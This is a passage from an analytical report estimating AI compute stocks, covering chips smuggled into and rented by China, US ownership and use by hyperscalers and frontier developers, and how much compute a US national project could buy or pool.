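To estimate resales, the study multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, drawing on news reports for both. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and one described an order for 2,000. The model allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most with yearly sales of between 204 and 12,000 chips. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 for the months when the United States banned the H20, because the *Financial Times* reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips then. The model also adds chips that buyers smuggled in for themselves. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a range from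 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate averages random draws from the two sides, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are mostly unrelated. Some cases appear on both sides, and the chips in the *Financial Times* report may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment, so the published range could be too narrow.

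Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria used their figure for 2024 and modelled 2025 himself, for a total of 452,000 H100e and a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than Zakaria's in number of chips but 47% higher in H100e. The difference is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in fewer old A100s in 2024 and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

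The three estimates are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they share a method. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's model of the resale market also follows it. The estimates also depend on a few large cases. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Trade data provide a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. If all of that went on AI servers, it would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which is about 30% of the median estimate, through Malaysia alone. This makes a very low total unlikely, but it cannot show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, counted only the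 chips named in six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

### Compute rented abroad

American rules stop Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips but generally let them rent the same chips in another country. The rules don't limit how many a customer can rent. These rented chips may be China's largest source of compute, but counts based on location or ownership leave them out of its total.

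Zakaria's estimate is just over 1 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. He added up the data centres that Chinese companies are known or thought to use, mostly in South-East Asia, then multiplied the sum by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. The most important uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and the American company Oracle. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

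King set wider limits. Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, she removed chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out, which left 16 million. Subtracting what the American frontier developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowered the figure to about 9 million. This upper limit is all the compute that anyone could rent, not a realistic estimate. Her lower limit of 670,000 counts only rentals that journalists have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it. The lower limit is almost the same as Epoch AI's median for smuggling, but only by coincidence.

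The same company can be a source of both smuggled and rented chips. The smuggling estimate includes Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Nvidia found 86,000 others, and any of those that serve Chinese customers would count as rented.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems to overstate the problem. Most of the data traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and a company can bring its training data to the chips. Fortune (2025) described a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

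### Two estimates of China's total

Zakaria's four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He did not subtract chips that have burnt out. His colleague Nick Corvino tried to work out the total from what Chinese AI models need, in ChinaTalk's companion article. His calculation has four steps:

1. He estimated the work of all Chinese AI services, from chatbots to video recommendations and surveillance, at about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
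2. He assumed that chips set aside for these services are busy 55% of the time, so the services need 237,000 / 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
3. He estimated training at 298 million H100e-hours a year, starting from the hours DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year on his assumptions, so this takes another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. He assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and 558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million.

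The total depends heavily on the last step, the assumed share of chips in use. If 10% are in use, the total is 5.6 million, and if 30% are, it is 1.9 million. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and ranges that others had proposed.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs, and the 20% is supposed to cover idle chips too. On Corvino's definition, the average compute in use should be divided by 20%. Training uses about 34,000 H100e on average (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year), so the total in use is about 271,000. Dividing that by 0.20 gives 1.4 million, half of his published figure.

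Zakaria's count is therefore the better guide, and Corvino's result does little to confirm it. Zakaria could be wrong about the number of hidden chips, while Corvino could be wrong about how heavily chips are used, both known and hidden. In a later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Corvino gives the two studies' result as 2.5 to 2.8 million and warns that a single total hides differences in quality.

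Without rented compute, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million H100e. Replacing his smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the total to 2.0 million, which agrees with the customs estimate that about 10% of the world's compute is in China.

### Additions in 2026

Huawei's expected 880,000 H100e is the most certain part of what China will add in 2026. Smuggling would add another 480,000 if it continued at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, but it may well have slowed, because American authorities broke up several large operations and the rules on legal sales loosened. H200s could add up to a million. Together these sources would add 1.4 to 2.4 million H100e and raise China's stock to between 3.4 and 4.4 million by the end of the year, about 7 to 9% of a world stock near 50 million. Smaller Chinese chip designers would add somewhat more.

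Demand could grow faster than this. Corvino calculates that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its use of AI models doubled during the year, and 11 million if it grew fivefold. Even if his method overstates the need by half, fivefold growth would require more chips than China is likely to have at home, so its companies would have to rent more abroad or use their existing chips more intensively.

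| Source of compute | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, without H200s | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| H200 deliveries | 0 | Unknown | 1,000,000 | During 2026 | High figure from IFP's export limit |
| Chinese designers | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei alone, sales to date | Not given | About 890,000 | Not given | End of March 2026 | Calculated from Cottier and Bye |
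| Huawei alone, output for the year | Not given | 880,000 | Not given | 2026 forecast | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 | End of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 | Near 670,000 | 9,000,000 | May 2026 | King |
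| Total, from chips supplied | 1,800,000 | 2,800,000 | 4,800,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Total, from what models need | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 | 5,600,000 | Spring 2026 | ChinaTalk |

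## Who owns and uses compute inside the United States

About 68% of the world's AI compute was in the United States at the end of 2025. But no company owned more than about a quarter of the world's total, and no AI developer used more than about 11% of the compute running at the time. To control most American compute, a national project would need chips from many companies.

### The owners

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The true rise may have been smaller, because the count omits Google's and Amazon's older chips, which would have been a larger share of the total in early 2024.

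Google had about 5 million H100e, two and a half times all the compute in China. Its own TPUs provided about 3.7 million, and Nvidia chips most of the rest. Meta had 2.3 million, from Nvidia and AMD. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had about 6.9 million. The next-largest owner was probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000. It is the biggest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The developer xAI, since bought by SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, owned about 550,000.

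### How researchers assign chips to owners

The hyperscalers rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia is harder, because it has many customers and often sells to them through server makers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides its chips in four steps:

1. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. In 2024 and 2025 it was usually about half.
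2. Financial analysts estimate each company's part. Bloomberg's analysts gave Microsoft 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and chip counts from the research firm Omdia imply 18%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over a fifth.
3. The researchers compare the result with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of its fast-growing budget. That seemed unlikely, so they raised the share to about 13%.
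4. They convert revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than other buyers, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they make up a fraction h of the market and their discount is d, they get (1 − h × d) / (1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at 0.5 and d at 0.1, the factor is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06.

The analysts' figures date from 2024 and early 2025, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the researchers assigned most of the stock using older shares that they adjusted. Nvidia's own statements limit the possible error in the hyperscalers' combined total but not in the split among them, so the 71% is more reliable than the figure for Microsoft or Amazon alone. Until 15 April 2026, the data also overstated the world total by about 1 million H100e, because the researchers had not properly subtracted Oracle's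 Nvidia chips from the "Other" category (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, and nobody has a full list of them. Many are neoclouds. Another is Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. A substantial part of this share is not American. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments promote and companies usually own. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations.

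### The users

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute and Google and Meta use much of theirs for other things. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five frontier developers (companies or divisions that build the most capable general models) had for research, training and inference. The last column divides each median estimate by the 16 million H100e probably running worldwide.

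| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |
| Total of medians | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

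The five developers together therefore used well under half of the world's running compute. If all five figures were at the top of their ranges, the total would be 8.8 million H100e, or 55%, but it is unlikely that all five estimates are that far off in the same direction.

If chips take two quarters instead of one to go into service, only about 12 million H100e were running. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab would also fall, since they start from chips sold to the parent companies. The five developers' share would then be about 47%. With a lag of half a quarter, the share would be about 38%.

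For a US project, the more useful comparison is with compute in the United States. If the country had 68% of running compute, the same as its share of the stock, it had about 10.9 million H100e. OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 16% of that, and the five developers' total would be 56%. Both percentages are upper limits because the developers also use some data centres abroad. A project that took over everything these five companies use for frontier AI would have a consolidation fraction of little more than half.

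### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.74 million H100e

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported this capacity as electrical power, which tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts (GW), and then reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips.

The researchers think the 1.9 GW is probably the power of the computing equipment alone, but allow a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other losses. After small corrections for rounding and possible error, their median estimate for the equipment is 1,950 megawatts (MW).

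Next they estimate how much power each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, and a GB200, a Blackwell chip, about 2,090 watts, but the GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the researchers assume the chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold.

That gives about 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 Blackwells at the end of 2025. Together, these 248 chips equal 401 H100e (148 from the older chips and 253 from the Blackwells) and need about 424 kilowatts, which works out to roughly 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 MW would power 1.84 million H100e. The published median of 1.74 million is lower partly because OpenAI's fleet also includes older, less efficient A100s.

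The largest risk of error is in the first step, because if OpenAI's power figure included cooling, its compute could have been only a little over 1 million H100e. A second calculation makes this less likely. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would rent 1.64 million H100e at that year's prices (range 1.14 to 2.41 million). The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

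In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research, including training. A government that took over all of this compute would have to either stop serving about a billion users or leave about half the chips running inference.

### How firm the other estimates are

**Google DeepMind.** The estimate starts from Google's 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the rest, which gives it 46% of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100e. Its real share could be from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. Adding the compute for DeepMind's consumer products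 would leave little for Google's other internal work.

The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo OpenAI sent its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Blackwells. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, which gives the total some support. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI in 2025, while according to the memo it had about 74% as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

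The researchers assume that Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta set up in 2025, used about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33 to 80%. They call this assumption rough. They also add about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have rented.

**SpaceXAI.** This is the most certain of the five estimates, because nearly all of the compute was at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed much of what they contain. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 H100e, compared with 615,000 in the table, because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of an extension to Colossus 2 was already running.

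### What the rest of the compute does

Perhaps half of the other 9.9 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were outside the United States. Among American companies, one of the largest uses of this compute was recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's median assumptions imply that Meta used about 830,000 H100e mainly for these systems and that Google used about 740,000 for recommendations, search, translation and other internal work outside DeepMind. The two amounts together roughly equal DeepMind's compute.

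Companies earn a great deal of money from these chips. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, and it credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. A project that took the chips would reduce the income that pays for new data centres.

Cloud customers use another large part. They include smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other customers generate images and sound, or work on biology and robotics. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* lists these as likely uses but gives no figures. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models, using an unknown amount of compute.

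### Why the leaders' share is rising

Epoch AI's estimates for the same five developers add up to about 1.46 million H100e at the end of 2024, so their total grew by a factor of 4.2 in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If the world's running compute also tripled, the five developers' share of it rose from about 27% at the end of 2024 to 38% a year later. The 2024 share is less certain because the 2024 figures for Google and Meta are largely guesses.

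Among developers for which there is reasonably good data, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their compute fastest. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, and Anthropic's grew more than fivefold, from 209,000 H100 equivalents. Rising revenue and investment allowed both to rent more.

Epoch AI has worked out what would follow if the two kept growing faster than the world. Suppose they have 20% of running compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3, a gain of 33%. After t years it is:

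20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, which takes 2.4 years, and passes 80% within five years.

The result depends heavily on both growth rates. Chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, slower than the tripling assumed here, and Epoch AI reports signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the two leaders' stocks still quadruple each year, their share doubles in a year and a half. If their growth also slows to 2.5-fold, their share stays the same.

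The leading developers' compute cannot grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Other companies have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Once the leaders used most of the world's compute, they could quadruple their own every year only if chip production grew as fast. Epoch AI estimates that companies would then have to more than double their spending on AI data centres and chips every year, from a level close to $1 trillion. Dean also expected compute use to become concentrated among the leading developers.

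### Deals in 2026

Epoch AI has no formal forecast of the developers' compute for the end of 2026, but the companies' spending and contracts suggest another year of fast growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that its compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter alone, close to its total for 2025. If both companies quadruple their compute during the year, they will have about 11.7 million H100e. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e and 80% of it is in service, the two companies' combined share of running compute would rise from 18% to about 29%.

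In some of the largest deals, one developer rents chips from another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus sites, and its own developers could use about 1.1 million of them.

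The Colossus 1 deal gave Anthropic more compute without changing the five developers' combined share, because SpaceXAI gave up what Anthropic gained. It also changed who used a very large data centre within months, without changing who owned it. A government could in principle obtain compute the same way, by becoming the tenant.

Contracts for later years are larger still. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the chief executive of Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, describes three agreements:

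- Anthropic will get access to another 5 GW of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.
- OpenAI will deploy 1.3 GW of Broadcom chips in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 GW by 2029.
- Meta will deploy 3 GW of its own chip design by the end of 2028.

If chips were as efficient as Google's TPU fleet in 2025, at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, 5 GW would hold 5 million H100e, four times what Anthropic used at the end of that year. Newer chips would raise the number. Broadcom's figures had grown by the next quarter. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists 5 GW of chips for Anthropic in the following year and another 10 GW the year after. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. These are a supplier's statements to investors about chips that mostly do not exist yet,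 and the plans depend on finding the money and electricity.

The deals could also change who owns American compute. Until now, researchers could count every TPU as Google's. Broadcom plans to sell some directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so developers instead of hyperscalers may own part of the added compute.

### What the government owns

The federal government owns little AI compute by comparison. Most of its publicly known AI compute belongs to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run supercomputers for nuclear weapons research and civilian science. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each with almost the same rated 8-bit speed as an H100, so it counts as about 44,000 H100e. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has about 63,700 Intel chips, equal to roughly 54,000 H100e by rated speed.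 Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, uses older chips and has only about 7,000 H100e. Together, the three machines have about 105,000 H100e, or 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

In October 2025, the department announced plans for two more AI machines at Argonne. Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e, which is 14% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and 41% of SpaceXAI's. It would be large for a single site but well behind the leaders. An Amazon data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The department planned Solstice as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so the government might have to share it.

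The Genesis Mission does not add a separate stock of chips. President Trump's November 2025 executive order, which created the mission, directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The platform can also use cloud services and companies' machines, but the companies would still own them. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, mostly gives researchers time on existing federal machines and on capacity that companies donate. Counting it separately would count many of the same chips twice.

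With Solstice and Equinox complete, the five Department of Energy machines would have about 380,000 H100e, or about 1% of the 37 million H100e likely to be in the United States at the end of 2026. Classified systems would add to the government's total, but there is no public estimate of their size. A US project that used only these five machines would have less compute than any of the five frontier developers had at the end of 2025.

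## How much compute a US national project could buy or pool

The federal government's known machines will hold only about 1% of the AI compute in the United States, so a national project would have to buy new chips, take over chips that companies already use, or both. In July 2025, Berg and Ho analyzed both routes and concluded that a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run known at the time. Epoch AI now puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the projected run would still be about 400 times the size of the record.

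### Buying: three years of Apollo-scale spending

Berg and Ho assume that the government spends 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion, in each of three years, and then uses all the chips it has bought for one run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the money that goes on hardware |
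| 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² | Three yearly budgets, with a dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing speed each year |
| $244 billion | One year's budget |
| 2.2 × 10^10 | FLOP/s that a dollar buys in the first year, in 16-bit format |
| 8,640,000 | Seconds in 100 days |
| 0.4 | Utilisation, the fraction of their rated speed that the chips sustain |
| 2 | Gain from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers |

The formula does not give a number of chips, but the result corresponds to about 17 million H100e.

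An H100's 16-bit speed is about 990 teraFLOP/s, so the formula implies a price of $45,000 per H100 in the first year. The bare chip costs about $25,000 in Epoch AI's sales data, which leaves about $20,000 for servers and networking. Adding the 20% for non-hardware costs brings the total to $56,000 per H100e in the first year and $33,000 in the third. This looks realistic, since Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each, on Epoch AI's figures. Dean forecast much lower total costs, falling from $25,000 per H100e in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. At his prices, the same budget would buy 38 million H100e.

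The 80% for hardware probably doesn't need lowering, because the price of $45,000 already seems to include more than the chip. Chips alone make up 60 to 70% of spending on data centres, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. If the 80% covered only chips, correcting it to 65% would shrink the run to about 1 × 10^29 FLOP.

The number format and the length of the run matter more. Using 16-bit format would halve the result, and a run of 150 days would increase it by 50%. Epoch AI notes that many training runs now last more than 100 days.

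To finish the project by the end of 2027, the US government would have had to start spending in 2025, and it did not. A three-year project that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029. If a dollar continued to buy 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, the project could then carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

### Pooling: what companies were going to buy anyway

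For the other route, Berg and Ho estimated how much Nvidia hardware would be in the United States by the end of 2027 and assumed that one project would control most of it. They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024 by the American share of the world's AI compute and depreciated the hardware evenly over four years, which gave $99 billion of existing hardware. They then extended Nvidia's revenue trend, kept the American share constant, and again assumed that hardware makes up 80% of the total cost. The projection averaged about $230 billion a year, and the total came to 27 million H100e.

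They do not show how they converted the money into chips. At the buying route's prices, $99 billion plus $230 billion a year for three years would buy only about 23 million H100e, even if all of the $230 billion went on hardware. Spending that rises each year could explain the rest, because more of the money would be spent later, when compute is cheaper.

The step from chips to training is less accurate. Berg and Ho say that 27 million H100e would perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With an H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s and the 40% utilisation they use elsewhere, the result is lower:

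27,000,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 1.85 × 10^29 FLOP

To reach 3 × 10^29, the chips would have to sustain 65% of their rated speed or run for 162 days. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because the corrected figure is close to the headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

The figure of 27 million H100e now looks too low. It counts only Nvidia chips, which provide just over 60% of the world's AI compute, and it assumes a constant American share, which has in fact risen. Berg and Ho thought that adding Google's chips would not change their conclusions much. At the growth rates of the past two years, the United States probably reached 27 million H100e across all makes of chip around September 2026 and will have about 37 million by the end of the year. Its Nvidia chips alone should pass 27 million in early 2027.

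### The power estimate

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or 274 watts each, which is very low. They start from an eight-chip H100 server that draws 10,200 watts. That is 1,275 watts per chip, or about 1,400 with 10% added for cooling and other losses. They also assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, power per H100e would take almost five years to fall to 274 watts, but the project's chips would all ship within about three.

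The likely explanation is that the calculation multiplies power by the utilisation of 0.4, which Berg and Ho list among their power assumptions. Utilisation measures how much useful arithmetic a chip completes, not how much electricity it draws. A chip that is waiting for data still uses a good deal of power, and the site must be able to supply all its chips at full load. Without the factor of 0.4, the project needs 18.5 GW. Other evidence also points to at least twice the published figure:

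| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Dean's forecast for 2027 | 550 | 15 GW |
| World stock in January 2026, from The Decoder | Over 670 | Over 18 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the factor of 0.4 | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI | 1,090 | 29 GW |

OpenAI's fleet includes many older chips, so 29 GW is probably too high for hardware bought mostly in 2026 and 2027. A range of 15 to 20 GW is more plausible.

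This weakens the claim that electricity would not hold a project back. For the hardest case, in which all the chips are in one place, Berg and Ho pointed out that utilities already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, more than the 7.4 GW required. But 8.8 GW is only about half of 18.5 GW.

They also suggested expanding one of two sites where developers had already planned large power supplies: Abilene in Texas, with 3.4 GW, or Homer City in Pennsylvania, with 4.5 GW. The government would requisition the rest of the power from nearby stations. If the site needed 7.4 GW, the government would requisition a few per cent of either state's generating capacity. If it needed 18.5 GW, the government would requisition about 10% of Texas's capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's.

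The project could afford the generating capacity for an 18.5 GW site, but the equipment would be harder to find. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of capacity would cost about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast article, the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about 100 GW over five years, so the site would need almost a full year of their combined output.

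A project that left the chips in companies' own data centres would avoid most of this problem, because the companies must find power for them anyway. The 20 GW that CRN reported for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028 would be enough on its own. Electricity therefore limits how much compute a project could put in one place more than how much it could control.

### Private companies now outspend Apollo

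When Berg and Ho wrote, they expected American companies to spend close to the Apollo-scale budget of $244 billion a year on Nvidia hardware. Private spending has since risen far above that. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware, which is about three times the Apollo-scale budget. Some of that money pays for warehouses, ordinary servers and buildings abroad, but other companies are spending too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP.

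A project that only bought new chips would therefore control a minority of American compute. Spending $244 billion in 2027 would buy about 7 million H100e at Berg and Ho's prices, or about 16 million at Dean's. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the United States will have some 95 million H100e at the end of 2027, so the project would have 8 to 17% of the total. For comparison, OpenAI may have 7 million H100e by the end of 2026.

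Even those purchases might add little to the country's total compute. CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits the AI build-out and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If factories are already selling everything they can make, a new buyer with $244 billion pushes up prices or takes chips that other customers would have received. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out this effect on prices. When the other customers are American companies, the project gains compute that the country would have had anyway, more slowly and at greater expense than by pooling it.

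Government money would matter more if private money ran short. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders then lost confidence, federal spending could prevent factories from cutting production. The project's purchases would then add to American compute instead of displacing other buyers.

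### How much pooling would add

Berg and Ho also claim that consolidation without any extra spending would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the five leading developers together had 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's 1.74 million. All the operational compute in the United States was about 10.9 million H100e, 6.2 times OpenAI's. That total assumes an American share of operational compute of 68%. If the share was 72%, the average since 2022, the multiple is 6.6.

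The claimed 4 to 5 times OpenAI's compute was therefore possible but hard to reach. A project would have needed 7 to 8.7 million H100e, or 64 to 80% of all the AI compute running in the country. Merging the frontier developers would not have supplied enough, so the project would also have had to take chips from cloud customers or from the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

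The gain from pooling also shrinks as the leading developers grow. If OpenAI quadruples its compute in 2026 and the United States has 30 million operational H100e at the end of the year, a project that pooled all US compute would have only 4.3 times as much as OpenAI.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would allow a training run of a given size about a year sooner. Recent growth supports this estimate well. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a 3.5-fold gain is worth 9 to 11 months of growth, and a 6.2-fold gain is worth 14 to 16 months.

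### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential earlier estimate in 2024. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extended the growth of training compute, about threefold a year, to the largest cluster of chips:

| Year | H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions of dollars | 1 GW |
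| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's entry for 2026 was accurate, since the largest site, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100e. But he expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide that year, roughly half the actual figure. His later entries are much less certain. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity, though he argues that natural gas could supply it.

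These figures are for the largest cluster on the existing trend, whoever builds it. He connects them to a government project in the Situational Awareness chapter *IV. The Project*, which predicts that the leading developers will merge, more or less voluntarily, and that Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power by about 2027 or 2028. He therefore expected a project to both pool compute and buy more, on a scale well beyond Apollo. He puts Apollo's peak at 0.4% of GDP, half the figure Berg and Ho use for all of NASA. Berg and Ho's estimate for buying compute would fall to a training run of only 6 × 10^28 FLOP at that level of spending.

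### How much a single training run could use

The 30 million H100e likely to be running in the United States at the end of 2026 could in theory perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, reaching Berg and Ho's headline figure a year earlier than they projected. However, a project could not use all of them for one run.

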